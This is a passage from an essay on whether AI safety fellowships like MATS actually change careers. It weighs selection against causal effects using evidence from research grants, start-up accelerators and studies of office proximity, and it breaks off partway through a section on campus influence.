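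Yale's effective altruism group checked whether its interviews predicted how involved its fellows would become. The fellowship was a discussion course for students, and in most terms the group interviewed 20 to 40 applicants and admitted about 15. Organisers later ranked the participants by involvement, from dropping out to running the group. In four rounds during 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview scores and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. The group had expected a stronger correlation, and it stopped using the scores to choose between applicants who met a basic standard.

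With so few students, the results are imprecise, and together they are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3. They also cover only people who got in, which can hide a score's predictive value, as with MATS's coding test. The organisers pointed out that they had turned very few people away during some terms, so this could not fully explain the results.

First impressions of AI safety researchers seem to be unreliable too. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an anonymous senior researcher scored 60 junior people they had met before 2021 on how promising each had seemed then and how promising each seemed now. The average score rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is a lot when most scores were between 5 and 8. The two who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above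 average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early scores from memory, and knowing how people turned out probably made the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, a well-known group that tests AI models, writes in the same essay that she attended a machine learning bootcamp though she had probably scored below its usual admission standard. She found she was not much slower there than people with strong reputations as programmers.

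MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* examined a more concrete outcome by matching application data from four cohorts with fellows' later papers. Given one fellow who went on to publish and one who did not, a statistical model would have identified the one who published about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That figure is probably too high, because the model was tested on the same people used to build it, and in the smaller cohorts the true figure could be little better than chance. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record.

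This supports the sceptics, at least on papers. A count of alumni publications partly reflects strengths the fellows already had when they applied. The same problem affects comparisons between fellows. In the cohorts from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, 75 per cent of those whose last stage was an extension have published, compared with 59 per cent of those who did only the main programme. The extra months may have helped them finish, but fellows needed a mentor's endorsement and a good research plan to get an extension, so they were already more likely to publish.

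The sceptics are probably right, then, that the average fellow would do much better than the average applicant even without a fellowship. But according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, ranking people near the top is largely guesswork. If so, the last person admitted and the first one turned away should be nearly alike, and selection could not easily explain a later gap between them.

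### Skill or a line on a CV

Fellows could benefit by becoming better researchers or becoming easier to recognise as good ones. In the 2024 survey, 49 per cent of MATS alumni said the programme had increased their research or technical skills, and 38 per cent said it had given them career capital that employers could see.

In the 2025 survey, 32 people named increased skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The summary of MATS's results lists connections and credentials first and describes skill as a less common answer, although more people named skill than any other benefit. The CV and the reference have more mentions combined (51), but some people gave more than one answer, so these could come from as few as 30 people. The survey suggests that both skill and connections or credentials are common benefits.

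Employers value the information. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that having worked with someone, or having a strong reference from a trusted colleague, counted for more than qualifications, interviews or publications. Organisations have few senior people to supervise juniors, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm. A fellowship can let an employer work with someone before hiring them. Michael Chen worked with METR for months during the Astra fellowship and, Constellation reports, joined its policy team straight afterwards.

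If the main benefit of a fellowship is the credential, fellows may gain at the expense of other applicants. A reference from a well-known mentor moves a fellow ahead of someone equally able whom the programme turned away. As two readers of Thomas-Walters pointed out, the field still gains if employers make fewer hiring mistakes or spend less time searching. A programme could help in this way even if it taught fellows nothing and they would all have found some job in the field without it.

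But there may be more efficient ways to sort people. Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would leave less time for research. Others wanted longer assessments, because they often can't tell from a three-month project whether someone works well alone or only under close supervision. A longer fellowship makes more sense if it also improves the fellows' skills, but self-reports are weak evidence of that. Testing fellows' research judgement at the start and end of the programme would be better evidence, especially if some of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also took the tests.

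### Nobody has followed the people turned away

No AI safety fellowship seems to have published what happened to the applicants it rejected, though studies elsewhere have tracked people rejected for grants and start-up programmes. The closest thing in MATS's records is a count of people who reapplied. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26 per cent, had applied before. They did better than newcomers, mostly because a larger share of them passed the early stages of selection.

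Many people therefore keep trying after a rejection, and some improve. This makes it more likely that some fellows would eventually have reached the field without their place. But the figure excludes those who gave up, whom a programme might have kept.

Thomas-Walters proposes using records that the programmes already hold. A programme would take its old application scores, find out from public profiles who was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and compare people just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. This would not require a survey or disrupt a cohort, but programmes would have to establish whether they can legally use applicants' data this way.

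MATS has no single cut-off, because each stream ranks its own applicants. It could instead compare each stream's lowest-ranked people with offers to the highest-ranked people on its waiting list. In summer 2026 the waiting list had 63 people. If 80 per cent of the 63 lowest-ranked people with offers later worked in the field, compared with 70 per cent of those on the waiting list, the margin of error on that 10-point gap would be about 15 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With three cohorts of that size, the margin would fall to about 9 points, just small enough to detect the gap. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

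Some people on the waiting list will have gone to Astra, LASR Labs or Anthropic's fellowship instead. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds beyond its rivals, and a small gap could mean that all the programmes work equally well. The researchers would need to record which programme, if any, each person joined.

In reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and does not expect all of them to owe their jobs to the program. This is a fair reply to a study that counts only who ends up in the field. But researchers could use the same records to measure how many months each person took to get their first safety job, and Thomas-Walters thought this might even make the study easier.

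Another reader suggested admitting some of the best applicants by lottery, which would give the clearest answer. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, that a weaker cohort could be a serious loss when advanced AI may be only a few years away, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to checking what happened to people MATS has already turned away. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed evaluations of MATS and never published them, so MATS's largest funder may know more than the public does.

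A reader who works with the bootcamp organiser ML4Good raised a problem that perfect records would not solve. This person roughly estimates that the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants would miss those three. When someone else raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make most of its difference near the cut-off.

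She may be right about whether such people enter the field, but much less so about what they do there. Marius Hobbhahn would very likely have had a good research career without MATS, but he credits it with the existence of Apollo Research. A study comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out would help MATS decide whether to admit 140 people instead of 120, but a few cases like his could matter more than all the effects it measured.

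ML4Good has since published its own impact assessment, and says it will try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

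## What studies of other fellowships and accelerators found

Science funders and start-up programmes often keep records on the people they turn away, and researchers have used them to estimate how much a grant or a place changed someone's career. Most of these programmes last longer than MATS and Astra, and many take people who already have a PhD or a company. But the studies show roughly how much of the gap between accepted and rejected applicants comes from picking stronger applicants.

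### Comparing winners with near-winners

Several of these studies use regression discontinuity, the comparison around a cut-off that Thomas-Walters proposes for AI safety fellowships. Suppose a funder scores applicants out of 100 and gives a fellowship to everyone with 70 or more. Ten years later, it checks how many people in each score band work as researchers.

| Score | Fellowship | Share working as researchers |
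|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 20% |
| 65–69 | No | 25% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 40% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 45% |

If the bands are equally large, 42.5 per cent of the winners and 22.5 per cent of the losers are researchers, a gap of 20 points. But people with higher scores do better even within each group. The share rises by 5 points between the two losing bands and by 5 points between the two winning bands. If that trend continued across the cut-off, 30 per cent of the people in the 70–74 band would have become researchers without a fellowship. Since 40 per cent did with one, the fellowship added 10 points. The other 10 points of the gap are a selection effect.

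This works only if nothing else changes at a score of 70. If assessors raised their favourites from 69 to 70, the people just above the line would have been stronger to begin with. Researchers look for signs of this, such as unusually many applicants with exactly 70, or a sudden difference in age or past publications between the two sides. Even if they find none, the result applies only near the line and may not hold for someone who scored 95.

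Real programmes also don't follow their cut-offs exactly, because some winners decline and some people below the line get in. Researchers call this a fuzzy design. Suppose 80 per cent of people just above the line become fellows, as do 30 per cent of those just below. Crossing the line then determines whether someone becomes a fellow for only half of them, so a 5-point jump in outcomes means that the fellowship added 10 points for that half. Doubling the estimate also doubles its random error, and the error grows further when the cut-off has less influence on who gets in.

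### Fellowships that keep people in research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds postdoctoral fellowships, which let recent doctoral graduates pursue a project in a mentor's laboratory. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) used NIH records on 27,580 applicants from 1996 to 2008. Four or more years after applying, 25.6 per cent of those who received a fellowship had won an NIH research grant, compared with 12.6 per cent of those who did not.

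To find out how much of this gap the fellowship caused, the researchers dropped the applicants with the worst scores and those who applied to institutes with too few applicants to compare. They then matched winners with losers who had similar scores and backgrounds. Among these matched applicants, the fellowship raised the chance of getting a later research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and the chance of getting the large grant that marks a scientist as independent by 2.6 to 4.6 points. Selection therefore accounts for at least half of the original gap.

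The estimate depends a good deal on the matching method. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018), a working paper on applicants from the same years, put the effect at 6.3 to 8.2 points. The top of the range published five years later is 6.3 points.

Heggeness and colleagues concluded that, although reviewers score every application, there was no real cut-off to use for a regression discontinuity. They warn that NIH staff do not simply fund applications in order of score. With ten applicants and money for four, staff may pass over the third and fund the sixth, whose project fits the institute's priorities better. About one application in eight received a decision out of line with its score, and in some rounds it was one in five. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren,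 2011) had used the method on applicants from 1980 to 2000, and found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, a rise of 20 per cent.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a fuzzy design can allow for some departures from the ranking. The bigger problem, which matching shares, is that staff may choose people for reasons that also predict success. Staff read the whole application, while the researchers had only the score and some facts about each person, so they could not match on everything that staff saw. Neither method is as good as a lottery, but both suggest a modest benefit.

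MATS could guard against this difficulty if each mentor recorded a ranking before making offers and noted the reason for any departure from it.

The NIH result also depends on what rejected applicants did next. Many could take a postdoctoral job on their mentor's grant, apply to a foundation or try again. So the study mostly compares a prestigious fellowship with other ways of doing research, and gives little idea of what would happen to people who had no other way to do it. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, similarly suggested that NIH awards may have small effects because researchers who miss one grant find another. MATS, too, should make less difference to people who could go to Astra instead.

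NIH applicants were about 31 on average and had already spent years training as scientists. The measure of success is narrow, since a scientist who left for a biotechnology company would count as a failure. The records ran only to 2015, so people who applied in 2008 had at most seven years to win a grant, and part of the gap may come from winners getting a grant sooner.

### Grants that lead to more grants

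The Dutch national research council does follow its scores strictly, so its early-career grants, which give recent PhDs up to €250,000 each, are a better test. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers. The title refers to the idea that early success brings more success, whether or not the person is any better.

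Twenty-six per cent of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners received more than twice as much later research money as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after applying, 28 per cent of the winners and 19 per cent of the losers were full professors. Here too, some of the losers may simply have been taking longer.

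The losers were less likely to win a mid-career grant partly because they were less likely to apply for one. Only 40 per cent applied, compared with 59 per cent of the winners. Among applicants, about 25 per cent of losers and 44 per cent of winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a grant instead of 10 per cent, closing roughly a third of the gap.

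Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant improved the winners' research. Publications and citations rose with an applicant's rank but did not jump at the funding cut-off. This suggests that the credential alone can help people for years, which makes it harder to judge a fellowship by its alumni's jobs.

An AI safety fellowship like MATS has a better chance than the Dutch grants of improving people's work in one respect, because it gives newcomers a mentor. The Dutch grants gave money and time to people who had already learned to do research. But ten weeks is a short time for a fellowship to produce a lasting improvement.

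The Dutch gap may be unusually large. RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, analysed over 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*). Early winners again did better later, mainly because they applied more often. But among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20 per cent of winners and 18 per cent of losers later won a grant, a much smaller gap than in the Netherlands. The researchers counted only applications to the same funder, so they would have missed losers who found money elsewhere.

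The table compares the gap between all winners and all losers with the gap that remains between similar applicants.

| Later success | All applicants | Similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, any research grant | 13.0 points | 4.0–6.3 points |
| NIH, major independent grant | 10.4 points | 2.6–4.6 points |
| 14 programmes, later-career grant | 11 points | 2–3 points |

Comparing similar applicants removes more than half of the gap in every row. Selection could easily account for a larger share of the gap if MATS compared its fellows with everyone it rejected. NIH funded 43 per cent of the applicants in its sample, while MATS made offers to under 6 per cent of its applicants in summer 2026, and many of the rest were never plausible candidates.

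### Whether the research gets better

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who applied to the UK's Medical Research Council for their first grant as a project leader and reached the final panel between 2006 and 2016. Half of them won. The study gave more weight to losers who resembled the winners in age, past funding, publications and other respects, so that the two groups were alike on average. Here too, the winners later brought in more research income, but overall they did not publish significantly more or receive significantly more citations.

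Women who won were cited about a quarter of a standard deviation more than women who lost, while men showed no such gain. In interviews, women praised the protected time, mentoring and maternity policies that came with the awards, and 14 of the 24 had taken maternity leave during theirs. These benefits might explain the difference, but finding an effect in one group and not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

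The comparison may also overstate the awards' benefit. Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder, so that they could compare people who had an award with people who did not. Those 45 were probably among the most promising rejected applicants, so leaving them out makes the comparison group look weaker. An evaluation of MATS would have the same problem if it left out rejected applicants who went on to Astra or Anthropic's fellowship.

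Results are more encouraging for people at an earlier stage. The US National Science Foundation funds some graduate students for three years and gives an unfunded honourable mention to others who came close. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) followed 3,678 winners and honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005, selected so that the two groups had similar backgrounds. The award raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points, of taking a postdoctoral post by 5.7 and of taking any academic research post by 4.3. It had no significant effect on getting a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent professorship.

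These winners also published more and received more citations. A likely reason is that students at the start of their training have more to learn than people with a doctorate, so they gain more from extra research time. The effect was weaker among the top performers, though they still gained citations. This gives some support to Thomas-Walters's view that a programme makes most of its difference near the cut-off.

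The fellowship winners were more likely to publish with their advisers, although Graddy-Reed and colleagues had worried that students might become isolated once they no longer had to assist on their advisers' projects. A fellowship can apparently fund independence while keeping close supervision, as MATS and Astra intend. The researchers also mention an earlier study of funding for graduate students that found benefits for men and none for women. This is the reverse of the British pattern, and another reason not to rely much on either result.

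In the American studies, a fellowship made people about 2.5 to 6 percentage points more likely to stay in research or lead it. The same effect at MATS would add three to eight careers per cohort of 120, at roughly $500,000 to $1.3 million each in stipends and computing. AI Safety Camp's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is close to this, although it came from a different method. The effect at MATS could well be higher, because the American applicants had already committed to research, while some MATS fellows are deciding whether to enter a new field. But if MATS were responsible for half of its alumni's careers, its effect would be several times larger than these studies found.

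### Money, desks and mentoring in Start-Up Chile

Business accelerators resemble AI safety programs more than research grants do. They take founders in cohorts for a few months and offer money, a shared office and mentors. In Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator that opened in 2010, only some participants got mentoring. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, used this difference to separate the effect of money and office space from the effect of everything else.

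Founders from around the world moved to Santiago for six months and worked in a shared office. Each received about $40,000 without giving up any of their company. Outside judges ranked the applications, and the programme normally took the top 100. Two months in, participants could give a five-minute pitch for a place in a smaller group that the researchers call the entrepreneurship school.

The school mainly offered advice and contacts rather than lessons. Founders had half-hour meetings each month with staff, peers and people from their industry to set goals and report on their progress. They also represented the programme at public events, met well-known visitors, and appeared on its website. With only about four months left, they probably spent less time with advisers than a MATS fellow spends with a mentor.

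The first comparison covered 3,258 applicants in seven cohorts, of whom 616 took part. Participants did better than rejected applicants overall. Among applicants near the admission cut-off, however, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found that taking part had no detectable effect on fundraising, staff numbers or survival, so money and a desk alone did not seem to improve these outcomes.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers could easily have missed a useful but moderate effect. Selectors often departed from the ranking, so being above the cut-off raised a founder's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. If taking part had raised the chance of finding an investor by 10 points, the rate for firms just above the cut-off would have been only 1.6 points higher than for those just below. Only 2.6 per cent of applicants raised money from professional investors,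 according to online records, and only 9 per cent answered the survey that the researchers sent to all applicants.

The second comparison covered 276 founders who gave a pitch, 59 of whom got into the school. Staff generally rejected founders who scored below 3.6, though this was never a formal rule, and reaching that score raised the chance of admission by about 52 percentage points. That effect was about three times as large as the first cut-off's, which partly makes up for the smaller sample.

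Near this cut-off, the school raised the probability of getting further funding by 21 per cent. It increased the average capital that firms raised from $37,000 to $112,000, and their average staff from 0.9 to 1.8 people. The outcomes cover up to 4.75 years after entry. The school had no detectable effect on whether firms survived.

These are large effects for a few meetings and introductions, and some are fragile. If the school had made no difference, chance would have produced a funding result this strong about 7 times in 100. Removing a single firm from the data raised that to about 12 in 100. Firms above the cut-off were more likely to have raised money from family and friends beforehand, although controlling for this hardly changed the results. Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.

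However, the pitch scores did not predict how firms would do once the researchers controlled for whether a firm scored above or below 3.6. That makes it less likely that the judges had simply picked the best companies. It also fits the finding by MATS and others that people near the top are hard to rank.

The result supports adding advice and contacts to money and a desk. Everyone who got into the school also had the money and the desk, so the study can't show whether the same advice would have worked online. It also can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the introductions or the prestige of being chosen.

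Start-Up Chile's applicants were 30 on average, close in age to many AI safety fellows, and its six months are close to Astra's five. But the founders' success depended on persuading investors, while a fellow is supposed to produce good research, which is harder to measure and may depend less on contacts. Most founders also came from abroad and may have moved away from their investors and customers. A fellow who goes to Berkeley moves towards likely employers, so a desk there could be more useful than one in Santiago.

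Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also cite research suggesting that accelerators help good firms succeed sooner and make weak ones fail sooner. They saw no sign of this in Chile. But if a fellowship helps someone find out in three months that research does not suit them, it may save them years, even though they would count as a failure in a placement survey.

### A randomised trial of supervision

A later experiment at Start-Up Chile tested one part of what the school had offered. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers randomly divided founders into two groups. Under the trial's public plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Study of the effectiveness of acceleration mechanisms for start-ups*, they would assign half of each cohort to "structured accountability" and compare survival, jobs, milestones, capital and sales. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Should entrepreneurs be supervised*, the founders in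 that half attended monthly sessions during their six-month stay, where they answered two set questions, one of them about their key strategic tasks.

Random assignment removes the selection problem, because on average the two groups differ only in the sessions. *Better Flee From Freedom?*, by Leatherbee, Gonzalez-Uribe and Kausel, analysed results for 361 companies and found that the sessions helped founders with less formal education a great deal, but did nothing for highly educated founders or even harmed their companies. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they explored the data afterwards. With enough subgroups to choose from, some will differ by chance, so another trial would need to confirm the pattern.

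Leatherbee and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. They cite earlier research in which having to account for one's plans improved routine work but made creative, open-ended work worse. A founder who has to report on last month's goals may stick to them even after learning they were wrong. A research fellow could make the same mistake, particularly with a plan they handed in halfway through the programme.

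Most AI safety fellows resemble the highly educated founders, so the trial gives reason to doubt that regular progress checks help fellows. It is only weak evidence against the value of MATS's research managers, who do more than check on progress. The trial also makes accountability a less likely explanation for the entrepreneurship school's success, leaving advice, contacts and prestige as the remaining explanations.

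The founders were poor judges of what helped them. The highly educated ones tended to want more structured accountability, which did not help them, while the less educated ones wanted less of it, although they benefited. If fellows are no better judges, the alumni surveys that most AI safety programmes rely on could lead organisers to keep the wrong parts of a programme.

MATS could run a similar trial without turning anyone away. It could randomly assign fellows to meet with a research manager either weekly or monthly, then have reviewers judge the research without knowing which group each fellow was in. That would avoid Kidd's objection to admitting people by lottery, since mentors would still choose their own fellows. With three cohorts of about 120, MATS would have roughly as many participants in one year as the Chilean trial had in two.

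## Does being in the same room matter?

The results from Start-Up Chile's entrepreneurship school can't show how much depended on sharing a building, and AI safety fellowships have the same problem. A MATS fellow gets together a mentor, a stipend, a respected name for their CV and a desk near other fellows, and any of these could explain what the fellow does next.

To isolate the effect of being near colleagues, researchers look for people who kept doing the same work while their distance from colleagues changed for an unrelated reason. This happened when offices closed in 2020 and when a Paris university had to remove asbestos from its buildings.

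### Engineers sent home

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studies software engineers at a large American online retailer. Engineers there can't add code to the live system until colleagues have reviewed and commented on it, so the firm has a written record of who gave feedback to whom. Before the pandemic, about half of the engineers at headquarters were on teams that sat together in one building, and a third were on teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. In 2020 the offices closed and everyone worked from home. The records from around the time of the closure cover 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments.

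The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change when an event affects one of them more than the other. Suppose engineers received these numbers of comments on each piece of code:

| | Offices open | Offices closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that sat together | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Team already split between buildings | 8 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

After the closure, the team that sat together got three fewer comments. The split team, which had less nearness to lose, still got 1.5 fewer, perhaps because the pandemic distracted everyone. Subtracting one fall from the other leaves 1.5 comments as the effect of losing nearness. This also excludes lasting differences between the teams. The team that sat together still gets half a comment more after the closure, possibly because it writes more complicated code, and that half comment is not part of the 1.5.

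All this assumes that, without the closure, feedback on both teams would have changed by the same amount (the "parallel trends" assumption). Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can look for signs that it is wrong.

Engineers on teams that sat together received 1.92 more comments per code change than engineers on split teams, a gap of 23.9 per cent. After the offices closed, the gap was 0.57 comments. Emanuel and colleagues also tracked the same engineers before and after the closure, and estimated the loss from no longer sitting together at 1.47 comments per code change, or 18.3 per cent.

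The assumption looks reasonable here. Feedback on the two kinds of team had followed parallel paths before the closure, and whether a team sat together often depended on whether a nearby desk was free when someone joined. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change. If the teams that sat together had moved on to easier work, outsiders would have commented less too.

Many of the lost comments were useful. Outside engineers rated a sample of comments, and the researchers trained a model to predict ratings for the rest. By these ratings, the number of comments that were helpful, well explained or easy to act on fell by 21 to 23 per cent. About half of the total loss in comments came from follow-up exchanges. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their team asked 48 per cent more follow-up questions online, so people apparently find it easier to type a second question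 to someone they see every day.

The count leaves out spoken feedback, so the full loss was probably larger. But on this estimate, more than four-fifths of the written feedback did not depend on sitting together. That is encouraging for remote fellowships such as SPAR, provided their mentors are equally willing to comment.

### Ten minutes' walk, or one person missing

Engineers whose teams were split between the two buildings received no more feedback than those whose teammates were spread across the country. The teams met daily for 10 to 15 minutes, and few people would walk ten minutes each way for that. Most teams also had a rule that if one person had to join by video, everyone did.

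One absent colleague could affect people who still sat side by side. Engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback if even one teammate worked in the other building. In 16 teams that had sat together until a new hire had to take a desk elsewhere, feedback among the original members fell by 1.71 comments per program compared with teams whose new hire sat with them. With only 16 such teams, a fall that large could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but it fits the broader pattern.

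Sitting near teammates mattered most to people with a lot to learn. When the offices closed, comments per program fell by 2.03 more for junior engineers who had sat with their team than for juniors on split teams. The difference was 2.47 for young engineers, 3.71 for women and 1.01 for men. It was larger for women partly because they asked fewer people for feedback once they were remote. Sitting near teammates had no detectable effect on feedback for engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm.

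MATS and Astra fellows are mostly newcomers, so they resemble the engineers who gained. People on Constellation's visiting fellowship already work full time in AI safety, so any benefit from three months in Berkeley is more likely to come from meeting people they would not otherwise have met than from extra comments on their work.

### What juniors gained and seniors gave up

To test whether more feedback improved the work, Emanuel and colleagues compared teams as people returned to the office in 2022 and 2023, because the firm had no data on code quality from before the closure. When the firm asked people to come in three days a week, engineers whose whole team was based at headquarters became 2.2 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to add files that someone deleted within six months, which happened with 15 per cent of programs. They also became 1.4 points less likely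 to introduce a serious bug, against an average of 3.5 per cent. The gains were roughly twice as large for younger and newer engineers.

This comparison is weaker than the one around the closure, because scattered teams had older and more experienced members and the estimates are less precise. But the gap was absent while the offices were closed and when people came in less often, as we would expect if proximity caused it. The gap also appeared with surprisingly little contact. Engineers came in 1.9 days a week on average, and on a typical weekday those on headquarters teams worked near 27 per cent of their teammates, compared with 13 per cent for those on scattered teams. The teams differed more in full attendance, with 58 per cent of headquarters teams having everybody present at least one day a month, against 1 per cent of scattered teams.

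Some of the benefit seems to last. While everyone was remote, engineers who had previously sat with their team wrote better code than those who had not, and the longer they had sat together, the better their code was. Other firms also seem to have noticed, since during the closure they hired away 1.2 per cent of these engineers each month, compared with 0.9 per cent of those from split teams. In an earlier version of the study, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) reported that sitting together held back pay rises at first and increased them later, but the newer version finds similar pay on both kinds of team. The retailer loses out when a trained engineer leaves, whereas a funder of AI safety benefits wherever a former fellow works, as long as it is still on safety.

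Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat with their team. Before the offices closed, seniors who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the firm's main code than seniors on teams that were apart. The average engineer wrote about two a month. The gap disappeared once the offices closed. After the return to the office three days a week, engineers on headquarters teams wrote 11.7 per cent fewer programs than those on scattered teams, and the shortfall was among the experienced ones. One senior engineer called the results "a punch in the gut", because she had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

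The researchers attribute the lost output to mentoring, since senior engineers write most of the extra feedback that comes from sitting together. General interruptions could explain some of it, although junior engineers sat in the same open-plan office before the closure and produced as much as juniors elsewhere.

Suppose a mentor who shares an office with a fellow loses 12 per cent of their own research time over ten weeks, or six working days. If a day of the mentor's research is worth two of the fellow's, sharing the office has to save the fellow 12 days to make up for the loss. If it is worth five, sharing has to save the fellow six weeks. MATS alumni said that the whole programme had brought their publications forward by about that much on average. A mentor whose own work is exceptionally valuable may therefore do more good by working at home most of the week, while a less senior mentor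 gives up much less by sitting among the fellows.

That trade-off also helps explain why studies of remote work seem to contradict one another. Emanuel and colleagues point out that the studies that find benefits tend to measure how much experienced people produce. Studies that find less benefit, or harm, more often look at quality or at people who are still learning.

### Neighbours in a start-up building

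Unlike the engineers, people from different organisations in a hub have no shared project and no duty to review each other's code. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, tested whether such people learn from each other anyway, using 251 start-ups that rented rooms in a five-storey building in the United States between 2014 and 2017.

The coworking space's managers gave each vacant room to a firm from a waiting list that favoured technology companies and local ones. Close neighbours were no more alike than firms farther apart, so the assignment was close to random. NBER's summary of the research, *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment* (2022), describes the rooms as randomly assigned.

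The researchers wanted to measure knowledge spillovers, meaning useful knowledge that passes between firms without anyone buying it. They recorded when a firm started using a web tool, such as an error or visitor tracker, that another firm on its floor already used. A firm was 2.5 percentage points more likely to do this if the two were within 20 metres on foot, about two offices apart. Beyond 20 metres, firms on the same floor had no more influence on each other than firms on different floors.

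The effect was stronger for kinds of tool that were new to the firm or came in many versions, and it disappeared where there were few options to choose from. This is what you would expect if people were exchanging advice.

Firms 21 to 30 metres apart influenced each other only if the shortest route between them passed through a kitchen or other common area. If influence fades as quickly with distance in Constellation's building, having a desk there is not enough to learn from most of the organisations in it, and how much people learn depends a good deal on where they eat.

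Firms also learned more from neighbours unlike themselves. Being close raised the chance of adopting a tool by 3.7 percentage points when two firms were in different markets, but by only 1.4 points when they had the same industry or type of customer. Similar firms probably know many of the same things already, or hear about them in other ways.

Roche and colleagues tracked who socialised using check-in records from a Friday lunch that drew about 250 people. Close neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches, and firms that differed from each other were less likely to. But when neighbours that differed did attend together, they learned the most from each other.

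Adopting a neighbour's software doesn't necessarily help a firm. But firms with moderately varied neighbours were also more likely to raise early funding, or more than $1 million, if they went to the lunches. This evidence is weaker than the result on tools, because founders chose whether to attend, and sociable founders may be better at raising money wherever they sit.

### Laboratories on the move in Paris

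The closest thing to an experiment on research itself comes from the Jussieu campus in Paris, which began removing asbestos in 1997. Over 17 years, the work forced laboratories to move at short notice, with little say over where they went. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used difference-in-differences to test whether pairs of labs published together more often after the moves put them in the same building. The moves brought 383 pairs together and separated another 248.

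Only 0.4 per cent of all pairs of labs published together in a given year. Sharing a building raised the chance of a joint paper by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as making joint work 3.5 times more likely. When labs in the same building collaborated, their papers were also 1.36 times as likely to be in the most cited quarter.

Most of the increase seemed to come from labs that had worked on different subjects. Researchers in labs with similar subjects may already have met at conferences or read each other's papers. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two groups of labs differ, but they are consistent with the pattern among the start-ups.

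The increase did not appear until at least two years after a move. Writing and publishing a paper accounts for some of that delay, but ten weeks in Berkeley is still very short by comparison. However, a brief meeting can sometimes start a collaboration. Catalini cites an experiment in which randomly chosen scientists from one university spent 90 minutes in a room sharing information. Afterwards they were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together.

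Moving pairs of Paris labs apart had no clear effect on whether they kept publishing together, although they gradually came to cite different literature. Clancy, in the innovation research newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes from such evidence that people need to be physically close to start and consolidate a relationship, but much less afterwards. This supports programmes that bring people together for a season and then let them work remotely, as MATS does when fellows take their extension elsewhere. But many of the Paris labs had been neighbours for years before they separated, so a relationship formed in ten weeks may be less likely to survive distance.

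Introductions can also make up for some distance. In *Proximity Matters*, a study of AI publications from 2001 to 2019, Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024) found that researchers who were farther apart were less likely to write a paper together, but that having collaborators in common helped most when the distance was large. People with shared collaborators also tend to have similar interests, which may explain part of this effect. Still, a well-connected mentor could probably give a remote fellow some of what a hub provides.

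During the moves, labs across the campus did a smaller share of their work with other labs. They published more with new neighbours, but not enough to offset the drop in work with labs in other buildings.

### Influence across a campus

Co-authorship doesn't show when a colleague changes someone's mind by talking to them. In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) asked researchers in 15 fields to rate how much papers they had cited had influenced their own, on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers covered about 12,000 cited works.

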